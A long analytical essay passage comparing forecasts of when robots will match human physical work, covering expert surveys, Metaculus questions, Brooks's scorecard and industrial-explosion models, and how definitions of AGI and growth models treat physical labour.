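AI Impacts also asks about particular tasks, which are easier to check. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee within 5.6 years, or by early 2022. They expected a robot to assemble any Lego set from its instructions within 8.4 years, and a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometers of city streets within 11.8 years. They expected AI to be capable of truck driving by 2027, retail sales by 2031 and surgery by 2053.

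The forecast date for folding laundry was at least four years too early. The best result, from the startup Sunday, is reliable enough, but the robot's median fold took more than two minutes, which is too slow for a store employee. The Lego date has also passed, and in February 2026 Rivière and Denain still rated furniture assembly as early-stage research. The running date may have been too late, as The Daily Upside reports that humanoids can already outrun Usain Bolt.

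The same researchers were far too pessimistic about mathematics. They expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, but language models were solving gold-medal Olympiad problems within ten years. They also expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI could match those entrants, which was the wrong order. They seem to have judged a task's difficulty by how hard people find it, which is the mistake that Moravec and Minsky described.

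### Prices, sales and a model Ferrari

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts and scores them once the outcome is clear. In July 2026, 112 forecasters there put the chance at 74% that a general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030, up from about 42% the previous November (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks*).

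The price is not much of an obstacle. Unitree's G1 already costs about $12,000, and Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task* describes the Nori A3, a home robot for about $1,600 that can allegedly load a dishwasher and fold clothes. So the answer depends on what counts as general-purpose and as learning from video. Metaculus users cite uncertainty about the resolution criteria as one reason to expect a yes. A cheap robot that picked up a few simple skills from video might resolve the question as yes even if it couldn't do much work.

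Sales forecasts come from fewer people. In October 2025, the 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected sales of 3.47 million humanoids for housework before 2031. Manufacturers made 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If output doubled every nine months from then on, they would have made about 2.7 million by the end of 2030, for all uses combined. The forecast therefore implies either faster growth or a very broad definition of a humanoid.

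A larger group was more cautious about Tesla. A November 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Will Tesla Bots be available to US consumers* (2024) shows a related question, on which 161 forecasters gave a median date of May 2029 for when consumers will be able to buy one, with a likely range from July 2027 to June 2033. They made these forecasts before Tesla's production line started. Tesla has since moved its own date for first deliveries to outside companies to late 2027, only about a year and a half before the forecasters' median date for consumers.

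One of Metaculus's most popular questions on general AI, about the "first general AI system", requires an AI that can control a robot to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. Another, about "weakly general" AI, has no physical test. On Metaculus's list of AGI questions in July 2026, the median was August 2028 for the "weakly general" question and October 2032 for the one with the robot test, a little over four years later.

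Those four years are only a rough measure of how far robots lag behind software, because the questions differ in other ways. The general question also requires a system to pass harder exams, programming problems and a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell it from a person. The weak question includes an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a conversation test modeled on a defunct prize. If the weak question stays open mainly because nobody has run those tests on a single system, the true gap between software and robots is wider than four years.

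Even an exact figure would measure only the delay until a single demonstration in one hobby. A lab could pass the Ferrari test with a slow, expensive robot. Frontier models have already assembled simpler objects using real robot arms, though very slowly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey from April and May 2026, doesn't directly address robots, because its definition of general AI excludes mainly physical occupations. But it gives some idea of how much forecasts depend on who is asked. If such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, expect it in 2047. Both dates are later than the 2042 that AI Impacts' researchers gave for machines that are better than humans at everything, including physical work.

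### Roboticists and company chiefs

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that his median estimate for robots able to run a household on their own was 2030. He expects robots to start with narrower jobs and improve by learning from the experience. In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, he argued that simulation, human video and handheld grippers are poor substitutes for data from real robots. His date therefore depends on companies finding enough jobs for robots that are not yet very reliable, a difficulty Goldberg's approach also faces.

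Brooks has kept the longest public record of dated predictions. On January 1, 2018 he published predictions about robots, driverless cars and spaceflight, and he has promised to grade them every year until 2050. Most give the earliest year he thinks something could happen. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. He predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, would be demonstrated in a lab no earlier than 2026, sold as an expensive product no earlier than 2030, and sold as an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

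In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) added a forecast, first made in March 2025, that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He argues that companies are collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing from it. He is confident that both points will hold for the next ten years, but less sure of his suspicion that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

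He also expects walking humanoids to remain unsafe around people. He estimates that the danger from a falling robot grows roughly with the cube of its weight, so a robot that weighs twice as much is about eight times as dangerous. Lighter robots would be safer, but they couldn't hold up an elderly person who needs help walking. Brooks expects useful robots, many with wheels and simple grippers, and predicts that companies will still call them humanoids.

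Heads of robotics companies give much earlier dates. David Reger, founder of the German company Neura Robotics, told Bloomberg that robots will take over every physical task in "the next two to five years", according to Tom's Guide. Brooks cites the unnamed head of another humanoid company, who expects robots in 10% of American households by 2030. That is about 13 million homes, several times the yearly world output that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable by then.

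Several executives were more careful and tried to lower expectations in a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that Brooks quotes. Kaan Dogrusoz, whose company Weave Robotics makes the laundry-folding home robot, compared today's humanoids to Apple's Newton, a 1990s handheld computer that was the right idea before the technology was ready.

Jacob Rintamaki, who writes about robotics, made one of the boldest near-term claims. He argued in *The One Nine Thesis* in early 2026 that robot manipulation "could be" as fast as a person's and at least 90% reliable across general real-world tasks by the end of the year. He acknowledged that robots were neither that fast nor that reliable at the time, and that the tests for measuring this were primitive.

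He reasoned that developers could improve robots in many ways at once, including simulation, internet video, first-person video, learning from people's preferences and more computation while the robot works. The home-robot company 1X had used only 900 hours of first-person video and 70 hours of teleoperation for its latest model, and he thought some of these inputs could grow more than a hundredfold within the year. He dismissed relying on paid teleoperation alone, because good recordings cost $40 to $60 an hour or more and real cups all differ slightly, whereas a word is always the same token to a language model.

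He was right about the data, since Dyna went on to use over a thousand times as much first-person video as 1X had. But Sunday's robot passed 90% in unfamiliar homes only at folding laundry, and by late summer nobody had announced a solution to any of Holson's harder chores. Speed was further off, since most robots were still several times slower than people. Unless something changes in the last weeks of the year, the claim will be wrong on both speed and generality.

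### Who has been right so far?

The table sets these forecasts against the record, using the stages of automation from demonstration to adoption.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Date or chance | Stage | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a store employee | 2022 | Reliable performance | Too early |
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | Assemble any Lego set | late 2024 | Reliable performance | Apparently too early |
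| AI Impacts survey | 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | Cost parity | Open |
| AI Impacts survey | 2024 | Every occupation automatable | 2098 | Cost parity | Open |
| Brooks | 2018 | Robot helps elderly people physically with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Early adoption | Almost certainly right |
| Brooks | 2018 | Driverless taxis that go anywhere in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Early adoption | Wrong, if remote help is allowed |
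| Brooks | 2025 | Deployed robots far less dexterous than people | Beyond 2036 | Reliable performance | Open |
| Levine | 2025 | Robots run a household alone | 2030 | Reliable performance | Open |
| Metaculus | 2025 | Humanoids sold for housework before 2031 | 3.47 million | Adoption | Open |
| Metaculus | 2025 | Tesla's robot on sale to US consumers | May 2029 | Early adoption | Open |
| Metaculus | 2026 | General-purpose robot under $20,000 before 2030 | 74% | Price only | Open |
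| Metaculus | 2026 | General AI that can also build a model Ferrari | October 2032 | Demonstration | Open |
| Rintamaki | 2026 | General manipulation at human speed, 90% reliable | End of 2026 | Reliable performance | Very likely wrong |
| Reger | 2026 | Robots take every physical task | 2028 to 2031 | Not stated | Open |

Brooks has the best record on deployment. In his August 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he graded two robot predictions early. He had predicted that before 2028 robots would not physically help elderly people with several tasks or carry parcels from a van into a house. He knew of no convincing demonstration of even one of the care tasks, such as getting someone out of bed. He now thinks he was too optimistic about home robots, since he has seen no lab demonstration in a home with real clutter and people in the way.

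His method favors him, though. A "no earlier than" forecast is correct whether the event happens a year later, fifty years later or never, so it is evidence about who expected robots too soon, not about when they will arrive. He also grades his own predictions. In the August update he agreed to count services like Waymo's, whose staff can advise a car remotely, toward his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 big American cities before 2028. He left open his prediction that no such service would let passengers choose any pickup and drop-off point in a major city before 2032. Waymo's riders already do that in several cities, so by the same standard he was too pessimistic by at least eight years.

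Other skeptics have been wrong about funding. The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted that funding for humanoids would dwindle because companies were struggling to find paying uses. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* concedes that funding instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. Figure raised more than $1 billion of that at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier. The skeptics may still be right about the robots' usefulness. But funding pays for data and factories, so skeptics who expected it to run out would also have expected slower progress than there has been.

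The company chiefs have the clearest incentive to forecast early dates, because they use them to raise money and recruit. A chief who says 2045 will probably lose investors to one who says 2028. Tesla has missed every major Optimus target since 2022. Reger's forecast would require robots to lift patients and wire houses by 2031, and nobody has yet shown a robot doing either reliably. Dogrusoz's caution is stronger evidence than Reger's confidence because it runs against his interest in selling robots, although a company selling a modest product also benefits when customers expect less of it.

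Levine also has a stake in the outcome, since Physical Intelligence's investors are betting on something like his forecast, but he is among the people who know the most about current robot policies. Brooks founded a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for some customers, and he has a reputation as a skeptic to protect. The AI Impacts researchers have the least to gain from any particular date, but they know less about robots, and their laundry forecast suggests that having less at stake did not make them much more accurate.

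Metaculus rewards accuracy, but a forecaster on a 2032 question waits years for the reward and may put little effort into the forecast. The site also rewards predicting how a question will resolve, which can differ from whether robots will be useful.

Demonstrations have recently come sooner than expected. Holson thought the hardest of his first chores would take a year or more, and Physical Intelligence's robots did them within three months. A forecaster relying only on Brooks's record would have missed that. Demonstrations alone are also a poor guide, since they would have led a forecaster to expect driverless taxis everywhere by 2017. For forecasts two or three years ahead, the people who said robots would not yet be in wide use have the better record. That record is much weaker evidence about 2035, because most of it comes from before robots could learn from hundreds of thousands of hours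 of recordings.

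## If AI masters cognitive work first, how fast could physical work follow?

Denain and Rivière's estimates of robot production assume that people design the robots, run the factories and manage the workers. If AI could do all that cognitive work, robots might spread much faster than past machines did. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made the best-known case for this in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. Their "industrial explosion" is a feedback loop in which robots build more robots and the factories that make them, so growth compounds.

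They expect physical work to follow cognitive work after a delay, because cognitive tasks leave more data to learn from and avoid the complications of the real world. Physical automation would also spread more slowly once it started. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as it is trained, but manufacturing millions of humanoids would take years, even from a perfect design.

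| Stage | Who does the physical work | Estimated speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labor | People following an AI's instructions | One-time gain of about 10 times in physical output | Gaps between average and top workers and firms |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots, which also build robots and factories | Number of robots doubles in about a year at first | What factories produce relative to their cost, and how soon a humanoid would pay for itself |
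| Nanotechnology | Machines on an atomic scale | Doubling in days or weeks | How fast fruit flies and rats breed |

The evidence for the nanotechnology stage is by far the weakest. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can copy itself in days, but they don't have to build industrial infrastructure such as steel mills. Robots would already have taken over ordinary physical jobs by then, so the other two stages matter more here.

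### People as the robots

An AI that can't yet control a robot hand well could still direct human workers, who have the balance, touch and dexterity that robots lack. A worker would wear a headset or carry a phone with a camera, and the AI would watch and explain what to do next. It could also coordinate large crews and redesign the work of whole factories. This needs no new robots, so it could start as soon as the AI was good enough.

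Davidson and Hadshar reach their tenfold gain by multiplying three estimates. AI guidance would bring average workers close to the best, who produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better planning would bring average firms close to the top firms, which are about three times as productive. People who lost cognitive jobs would double the number of manual workers. Using the upper figure for workers, the product is 12, which they round to 10. According to their forum summary, *The industrial explosion*, this gain could happen within a few years.

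This is probably too high. Top firms often have better machines, more valuable products and better workers as well as better planning, so multiplying the first two estimates counts some of the gain twice. Doubling the manual workforce is close to the limit, because about 2 billion of the world's 3.6 billion workers already do mostly physical work. The new manual workers would also need tools and machines. If each of the three estimates were 1.5, the total gain would be about 3.4 times.

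Instructions speed up only the part of a job spent working out what to do. If an apprentice electrician spends 30% of the day looking things up, waiting for advice and fixing mistakes, perfect guidance would raise output by about 43%. Output would double only if those activities took up half the day. Someone carrying bricks would gain much less.

Measured gains have been smaller than a doubling. In 2015 the logistics company DHL reported that warehouse workers in a short company trial picked items 25% faster with smart glasses that showed them where to go and what to take. The glasses displayed a list rather than advice from an AI.

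In a stricter test of AI guidance in the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 beginners to do biology laboratory work with help from either AI models or the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core series of tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The pooled results suggest that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true effect could plausibly range from reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it. Newer models might help more, as might an AI that watched continuously and pointed out mistakes as they happened.

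AI guidance doesn't help a worker who knows what to do but can't do it. An AI can tell a beginner to hold the welding torch closer, but a good weld still takes practice. Guidance can't make people stronger or less tired either, and it adds little on a production line where a machine sets the pace. Some workers would also refuse to be filmed and instructed all day.

The recordings could help robots replace the workers who made them. If a million people wore cameras for 2,000 working hours each, they would record 2 billion hours of video in a year, or about 228,000 years' worth. Even if developers discarded half, the rest would exceed Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap. The video would still not capture force or touch.

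### How fast could robots copy themselves?

Davidson and Hadshar estimated the first doubling time for autonomous robot factories in two ways. Both estimates assume today's physical technology and AI that controls robots as well as people control their bodies.

One way to estimate the speed is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output were new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar assume that working around the clock would roughly make up for the cost of labor, and that AI management could make the equipment two to four times as productive. Under those assumptions, the stock would double in a year or less.

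The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But a fleet that doubled every year would have to pay for its new factories in one year, whereas owners now spread that cost over perhaps ten. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cutting the pay of human designers and managers lowers it to about one.

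The result depends heavily on the robot's speed. At 40% of human speed instead of twice human speed, it would take about 25 months to pay for itself, before counting any new factories. Davidson and Hadshar also seem unsure of the total. They suggest about a year in their main text but end their appendix with "a few years", noting that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when in high demand.

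Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, made a more thorough estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Making steel takes ore and electricity, for example, and generating electricity takes turbines made of steel. He added the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then calculated how fast all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything they made. He assumed that robots and AI do all the work but production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

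Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026) adds the complications one by one. These are the results for factories that run day and night with realistic pauses for maintenance:

| Assumption added | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.0 years |
| Construction and deliveries take time | 1.2 years |
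| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots barely matters in this calculation, because making them takes only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy. But machinery has to grow from 1.1% to 17.1% of output, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Today's economy makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods to grow that fast immediately, so Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation and another two to double again. Robot output would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

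Later parts of the series look at faster growth. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if factories adapt their methods to robots. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* looks for an upper limit on growth, based on how long a power source takes to generate the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes ten days, that limits how fast an economy running on such panels can grow.

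These estimates are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting the method based on factory costs, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. Their agreement on a doubling time of about a year is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A forum user who shared Fin Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder (2026) commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

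Binder's key assumption is that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots well enough to do physical work. He argues that people have already shown what the hardware can do. They have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. This is a good argument against the view that robots need humanlike hands. But remote operators tend to be slow, and a self-reproducing economy needs robots that are fast and durable. The best current models can control robot arms only slowly and are weakest at tasks that need precise contact.

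He also argues that a few tasks robots can't do would not stop growth, because everyone whose job was automated could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. If they had to do one in three, it could only triple. Because much assembly, wiring and repair still requires dexterity, one in three may be closer to the truth at first.

### Would automated research shorten the wait?

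None of these doubling times includes the years needed to make robots good enough to start. AI researchers could shorten that period by designing better hands and motors, training policies, building more accurate simulators and running many experiments at once. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robot technology now doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

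In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho argue that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are to build. They find it plausible that automating AI research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts, but they are less sure that a huge number of these AIs could then build anything within a year or two. They propose choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating how long the technology would take to build. The only public example they could think of was Binder's work on energy, which found that a simple solar power system built by abundant robots could double in weeks.

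Suppose engineers need ten rounds of redesign to develop a robot hand, and each round takes two months of design, two months of waiting for parts and two months of testing. The project takes five years. If AI did the design work instantly, the project would still take three years and four months. If simulation also became accurate enough to replace eight of the ten rounds, it would take eight months.

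Faster thinking alone therefore saves only a third of the time in this example, and most of the possible gain comes from avoiding physical tests. Current simulators are too inaccurate to replace many of those tests. Running tests in parallel helps with only some problems. A thousand robots would need about seven minutes to make the 3,000 attempts that establish 99.9% reliability at folding laundry. Showing that a finger joint lasts five years would take much longer, although engineers can speed up wear tests by running parts harder.

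Permits and construction could also cause delays that research could not remove. Binder argues that bans would not last, because factories would move to neighboring states that allowed robots. But nursing homes and building sites have to be where the customers are, so local rules could hold back robots there for much longer. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. Those years could still make up much of the lag between cognitive and physical automation.

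### Robots in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might develop, combines most of these ideas. In its "race" ending, AI surpasses the best people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. In 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where they waive regulations. People who have lost their jobs move there to build factories, and an AI directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year, the zones make a million robots a month.

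That is 12 million robots a year, about a year after AI surpasses people. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible three years after a jump in demand, with people in charge. The scenario includes robots of many types, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. It also assumes that factories convert about five times faster than in the Second World War, and calls this a reasonable guess if a million superintelligent AIs were in charge.

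The zones' economy would double in about a year if it were fully autonomous, and faster while it could buy materials and equipment from the rest of the world. The evidence is an estimate that Tesla's Shanghai factory makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons. This comparison leaves out the mines, steelworks and suppliers that the factory depends on, and it treats a ton of cars as equivalent to a ton of factory, which it isn't. Binder's tables include the whole supply chain and still give roughly a year, so the estimated doubling time doesn't depend on the Tesla comparison.

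When they published the scenario, its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were later. Scott Alexander, one of the writers, describes the main opposing view in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Skeptics expect regulation and the time it takes to build factories, including the chip factories needed for better AI, to slow each round of automation, so the whole process would take decades.

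### A fleet that copies itself

A simple calculation shows why the doubling time matters so much. Suppose a million robots can do all the work of making more robots, including mining and building factories. The time to reach a given size is:

years = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting number)

Going from a million to a billion takes almost exactly ten doublings. A fleet that reproduces itself in one year would therefore need 10 years, and one that takes four years would need 40. Changing the assumptions gives:

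| Assumption | Copies itself in one year | Copies itself in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 10 years | 40 years |
| Ordinary factories add 5 million robots a year | 7 years | 21 years |
| Doubling time halves after every three doublings | 5 years | 22 years |
| Robots wear out after three years | 11 years | Never |

Help from ordinary factories matters most to the slow fleet, because that fleet takes so long to grow from a small base. The halving row uses Davidson and Hadshar's economy-wide estimate that costs halve after about three doublings of output. They think the number for robots is between one and five doublings.

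The last row matters most for today's robots. If a robot takes four years to make a copy but lasts only three, the fleet shrinks. If it lasts five years, it can only replace itself. Agility expects its Digit robots to last that long, but this is unproven.

A billion robots drawing about 1 kilowatt each, the figure Binder uses, would also need about 1,000 gigawatts of power, more than a quarter of the world's current electricity generation. The fast fleet would need that within ten years, on top of the power for its mines and factories.

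In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a skeptic debating the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated that going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion humanoids would take 10 to 20 years. That is consistent with the fast fleet if the first million robots take a few years to build. But the skeptic thought current humanoids were nowhere near such a prototype, so the disagreement is largely about when one will exist.

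## Does transformative AI require robots?

Forecasts of "transformative AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) often don't specify whether the AI has to do physical work. If physical work is required, AI can't qualify until capable robots exist. Otherwise, it could qualify while people still did nearly all the world's lifting, cleaning and building.

### How the definitions treat physical work

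The term "transformative AI" comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and gave three ways AI could qualify. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then transforms the world. It could do the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people. Or it could power surveillance, weapons or similar technology that transforms the world directly.

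Among the tests for transformative AI, only the one based on jobs and wages clearly requires robots. About 18% of the world's workers could do their jobs from home, so software alone would fall far short of automating a majority of jobs. It would probably fall short of a majority of wages too, because even in the United States, jobs that can be done entirely from home account for only 46% of wages.

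OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't exclude physical work or explain how to measure "most". By Barnett's count, people could do 34% of US tasks remotely, well short of most. But physical tasks take up only about 35% of US working hours, so an AI that did everything else, including non-physical work that people now have to do in person, would cover about 65% of working hours.

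Other definitions deliberately exclude physical abilities. Levels of AGI, a scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, rates AI on how well it performs tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can do, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The scale covers non-physical tasks, so an AI wouldn't need a robot body to count as AGI, though having one would make it more general.

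In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems on ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, memory and vision. GPT-5 scored 57%. They left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Their closest test to a physical skill is moving a mouse pointer quickly. They also caution that the score doesn't directly predict automation.

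The Forecasting Research Institute's survey sets a higher bar for cognitive work, requiring AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) does rate a system's ability to act physically, and it rates economic output separately. The economist Pascual Restrepo has the broadest definition. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he defines AGI as able to do all the work people now do, including physical work, which it does by controlling machines.

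Suppose that by 2035 AI does every computer task better and more cheaply than leading professionals, and learns and remembers as well as they do. Robots drive trucks, stock warehouses and fold laundry, but people still do most building, repairs and care. AI has sped up drug research, but nothing on the scale of the industrial revolution has happened.

| Definition | Does physical work count? | Would AI meet it in this version of 2035? |
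|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's levels | No | Yes, at a high level |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Mostly no | Probably, depending on the in-person parts of office and teaching jobs |
| OpenAI's charter | Yes | Depends on how "most" is measured |
| Karnofsky, jobs or wages | Yes | No |
| Karnofsky, science | Only where research needs it | Not yet |
| Restrepo | Yes | No |

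Because definitions of AGI differ, two people who bet on whether it would arrive by 2035 could each claim to have won. The definitions also can't be ranked from easiest to hardest to meet. Karnofsky's definition allows for AI that lacks many human abilities, so a system with a poor memory could fail a test that requires matching a well-educated adult and still invent the technology that transforms the world.

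### Why physical work could limit growth

In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers make nothing but houses. Each house takes one person-year of cognitive work, such as design, planning and accounts, and one person-year of physical work. With 50 people doing each kind of work, the economy builds 50 houses a year. Then AI takes over all the cognitive work for free. If the 50 office workers all learn to build, the economy makes 100 houses a year. Without robots, it can't make more than that, however good the AI becomes. If none of the office workers can build, output stays at 50.

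The limit depends on a house always needing a year of physical work. A better design might use parts that are quicker to install. Customers might also spend less on houses and more on things that need little physical work, such as films or online lessons. If cognitive work could always replace physical work in one of these ways, output would have no limit.

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is 0.5, a 10% rise in the relative cost of physical work leads firms to use about 5% less of it relative to cognitive work. At zero, the proportions are fixed. Below one, physical work eventually limits output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for the gain when some share of the economy's work becomes free and unlimited. Adding a term for workers who switch jobs gives:

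gain = m × [1 ÷ (1 − s)]<sup>σ ÷ (1 − σ)</sup>

Here s is the automated work's share of total costs, and m is how many times larger the workforce in the remaining jobs becomes. If half of all work is cognitive, the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity (σ) | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they all switch to physical work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times today's | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
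| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

### How much could the economy grow without robots?

In an essay for Epoch AI, Barnett used a model of this kind. He assumed that 34% of work is remote, that AI increases the amount of remote work 100- to 1,000-fold, and that half of the displaced workers find in-person work. With an elasticity of 0.5, which he considered pessimistic, US output roughly doubles. With an elasticity of 10, it grows more than tenfold. If these changes took a decade, the economy would grow by more than 7% a year in the pessimistic case and more than 25% in the optimistic one.

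He preferred the high elasticity because of evidence from the pandemic. About a third of US workers suddenly began working remotely, yet output fell only about 9%, and much of that may have come from people who stopped working. He also cited research on how easily college-educated workers can replace other workers, which suggests an elasticity of about 4. His own fit to the data gave 12.9, which he advised readers to take "with a huge grain of salt". The small drop in output may instead mean that much in-person work could always have been done remotely. Barnett replied that, if so, AI could automate more than 34% of work, so the effect would still be enormous.

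But the pandemic is weak evidence for his conclusion. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* points out that the tasks that moved online were the easiest to move. Government spending also helped hold up output. The fact that accountants could work from home doesn't show that more accounting can replace bricklaying.

The comment also shows that a high elasticity may not last. It describes an economy with an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm that each need some remote and some in-person work. Customers switch easily between the two firms, so the overall elasticity starts at about 10, the same as Barnett's. When in-person work has a weight of 1% in accounting, a thousandfold increase in remote work raises output about 50-fold, because nearly everything shifts to accounting. When the weight is 25%, output stops rising at about 2.3 times its starting level. So growth without robots depends heavily on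 whether some large part of the economy can operate with almost no physical work.

Jones and Tonetti are much more pessimistic than Barnett. In a preliminary paper, they treat tasks as links in a chain, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them, and assume cognitive labor accounts for a third of GDP. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by only about 18%, equal to about eight years of growth at 2%. That estimate assumes displaced workers don't move to other tasks. If they all did, and the amount of machinery stayed the same, the gain would be nearly 50%.

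They also simulated what happens as automation spreads to more tasks, including research. If machines keep improving relative to people as fast as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches nearly 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. If 5% of tasks could never be automated, making the other 95% free would raise output only about 3.6-fold. Most of their examples of tasks people will probably keep doing for decades need a body, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping someone with dementia through a confused night.

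The historical half of the paper supports the idea that weak links matter. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth that followed. But Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic". When they halved its estimates, the yearly advantage of machines over people fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The simulations are therefore much less certain than the basic point about weak links.

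Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to these weak links. The timing of automation also matters. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier than Jones does and therefore forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. If robots arrive soon after cognitive AI, physical work limits growth for only a few years, so the size of the limit matters much less.

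### If machines can eventually do everything

Restrepo studied what happens after the last bottleneck disappears. He called work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without either more of it or an endlessly rising price for it. Growing food and maintaining power plants are likely examples, while arts and crafts may not be. He assumed that a finite amount of computing can reproduce any human work, and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

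In the model, machines do all bottleneck work in the long run, and the economy grows as fast as its supply of computing. People can still earn wages, but no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. If a machine could do an hour of an electrician's work for $8, an electrician could not charge more than $8 for it. Average wages would be higher than before AGI, but they would grow more slowly than the economy, so labor's share of income would fall toward zero.

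Restrepo's model doesn't help much in deciding whether transformative AI needs robots, because it assumes that computers can control machines well enough to do any physical job. It also gives no dates. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) relaxes the assumption by making physical work far more expensive to automate than cognitive work, or impossible in some cases. In Bara's version, labor keeps a constant share of income if machines can never do some essential physical work and the elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive work is exactly one.

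If the elasticity is one, the economy also keeps growing without those robots. If physical work has a 50% share and computing grows by 20% a year, output grows by about 10% a year even if the workforce and its productivity don't change. Physical workers become rich because their work is scarce. In Jones and Tonetti's model, where the elasticity is 0.3, the same scarcity would eventually stop that growth.

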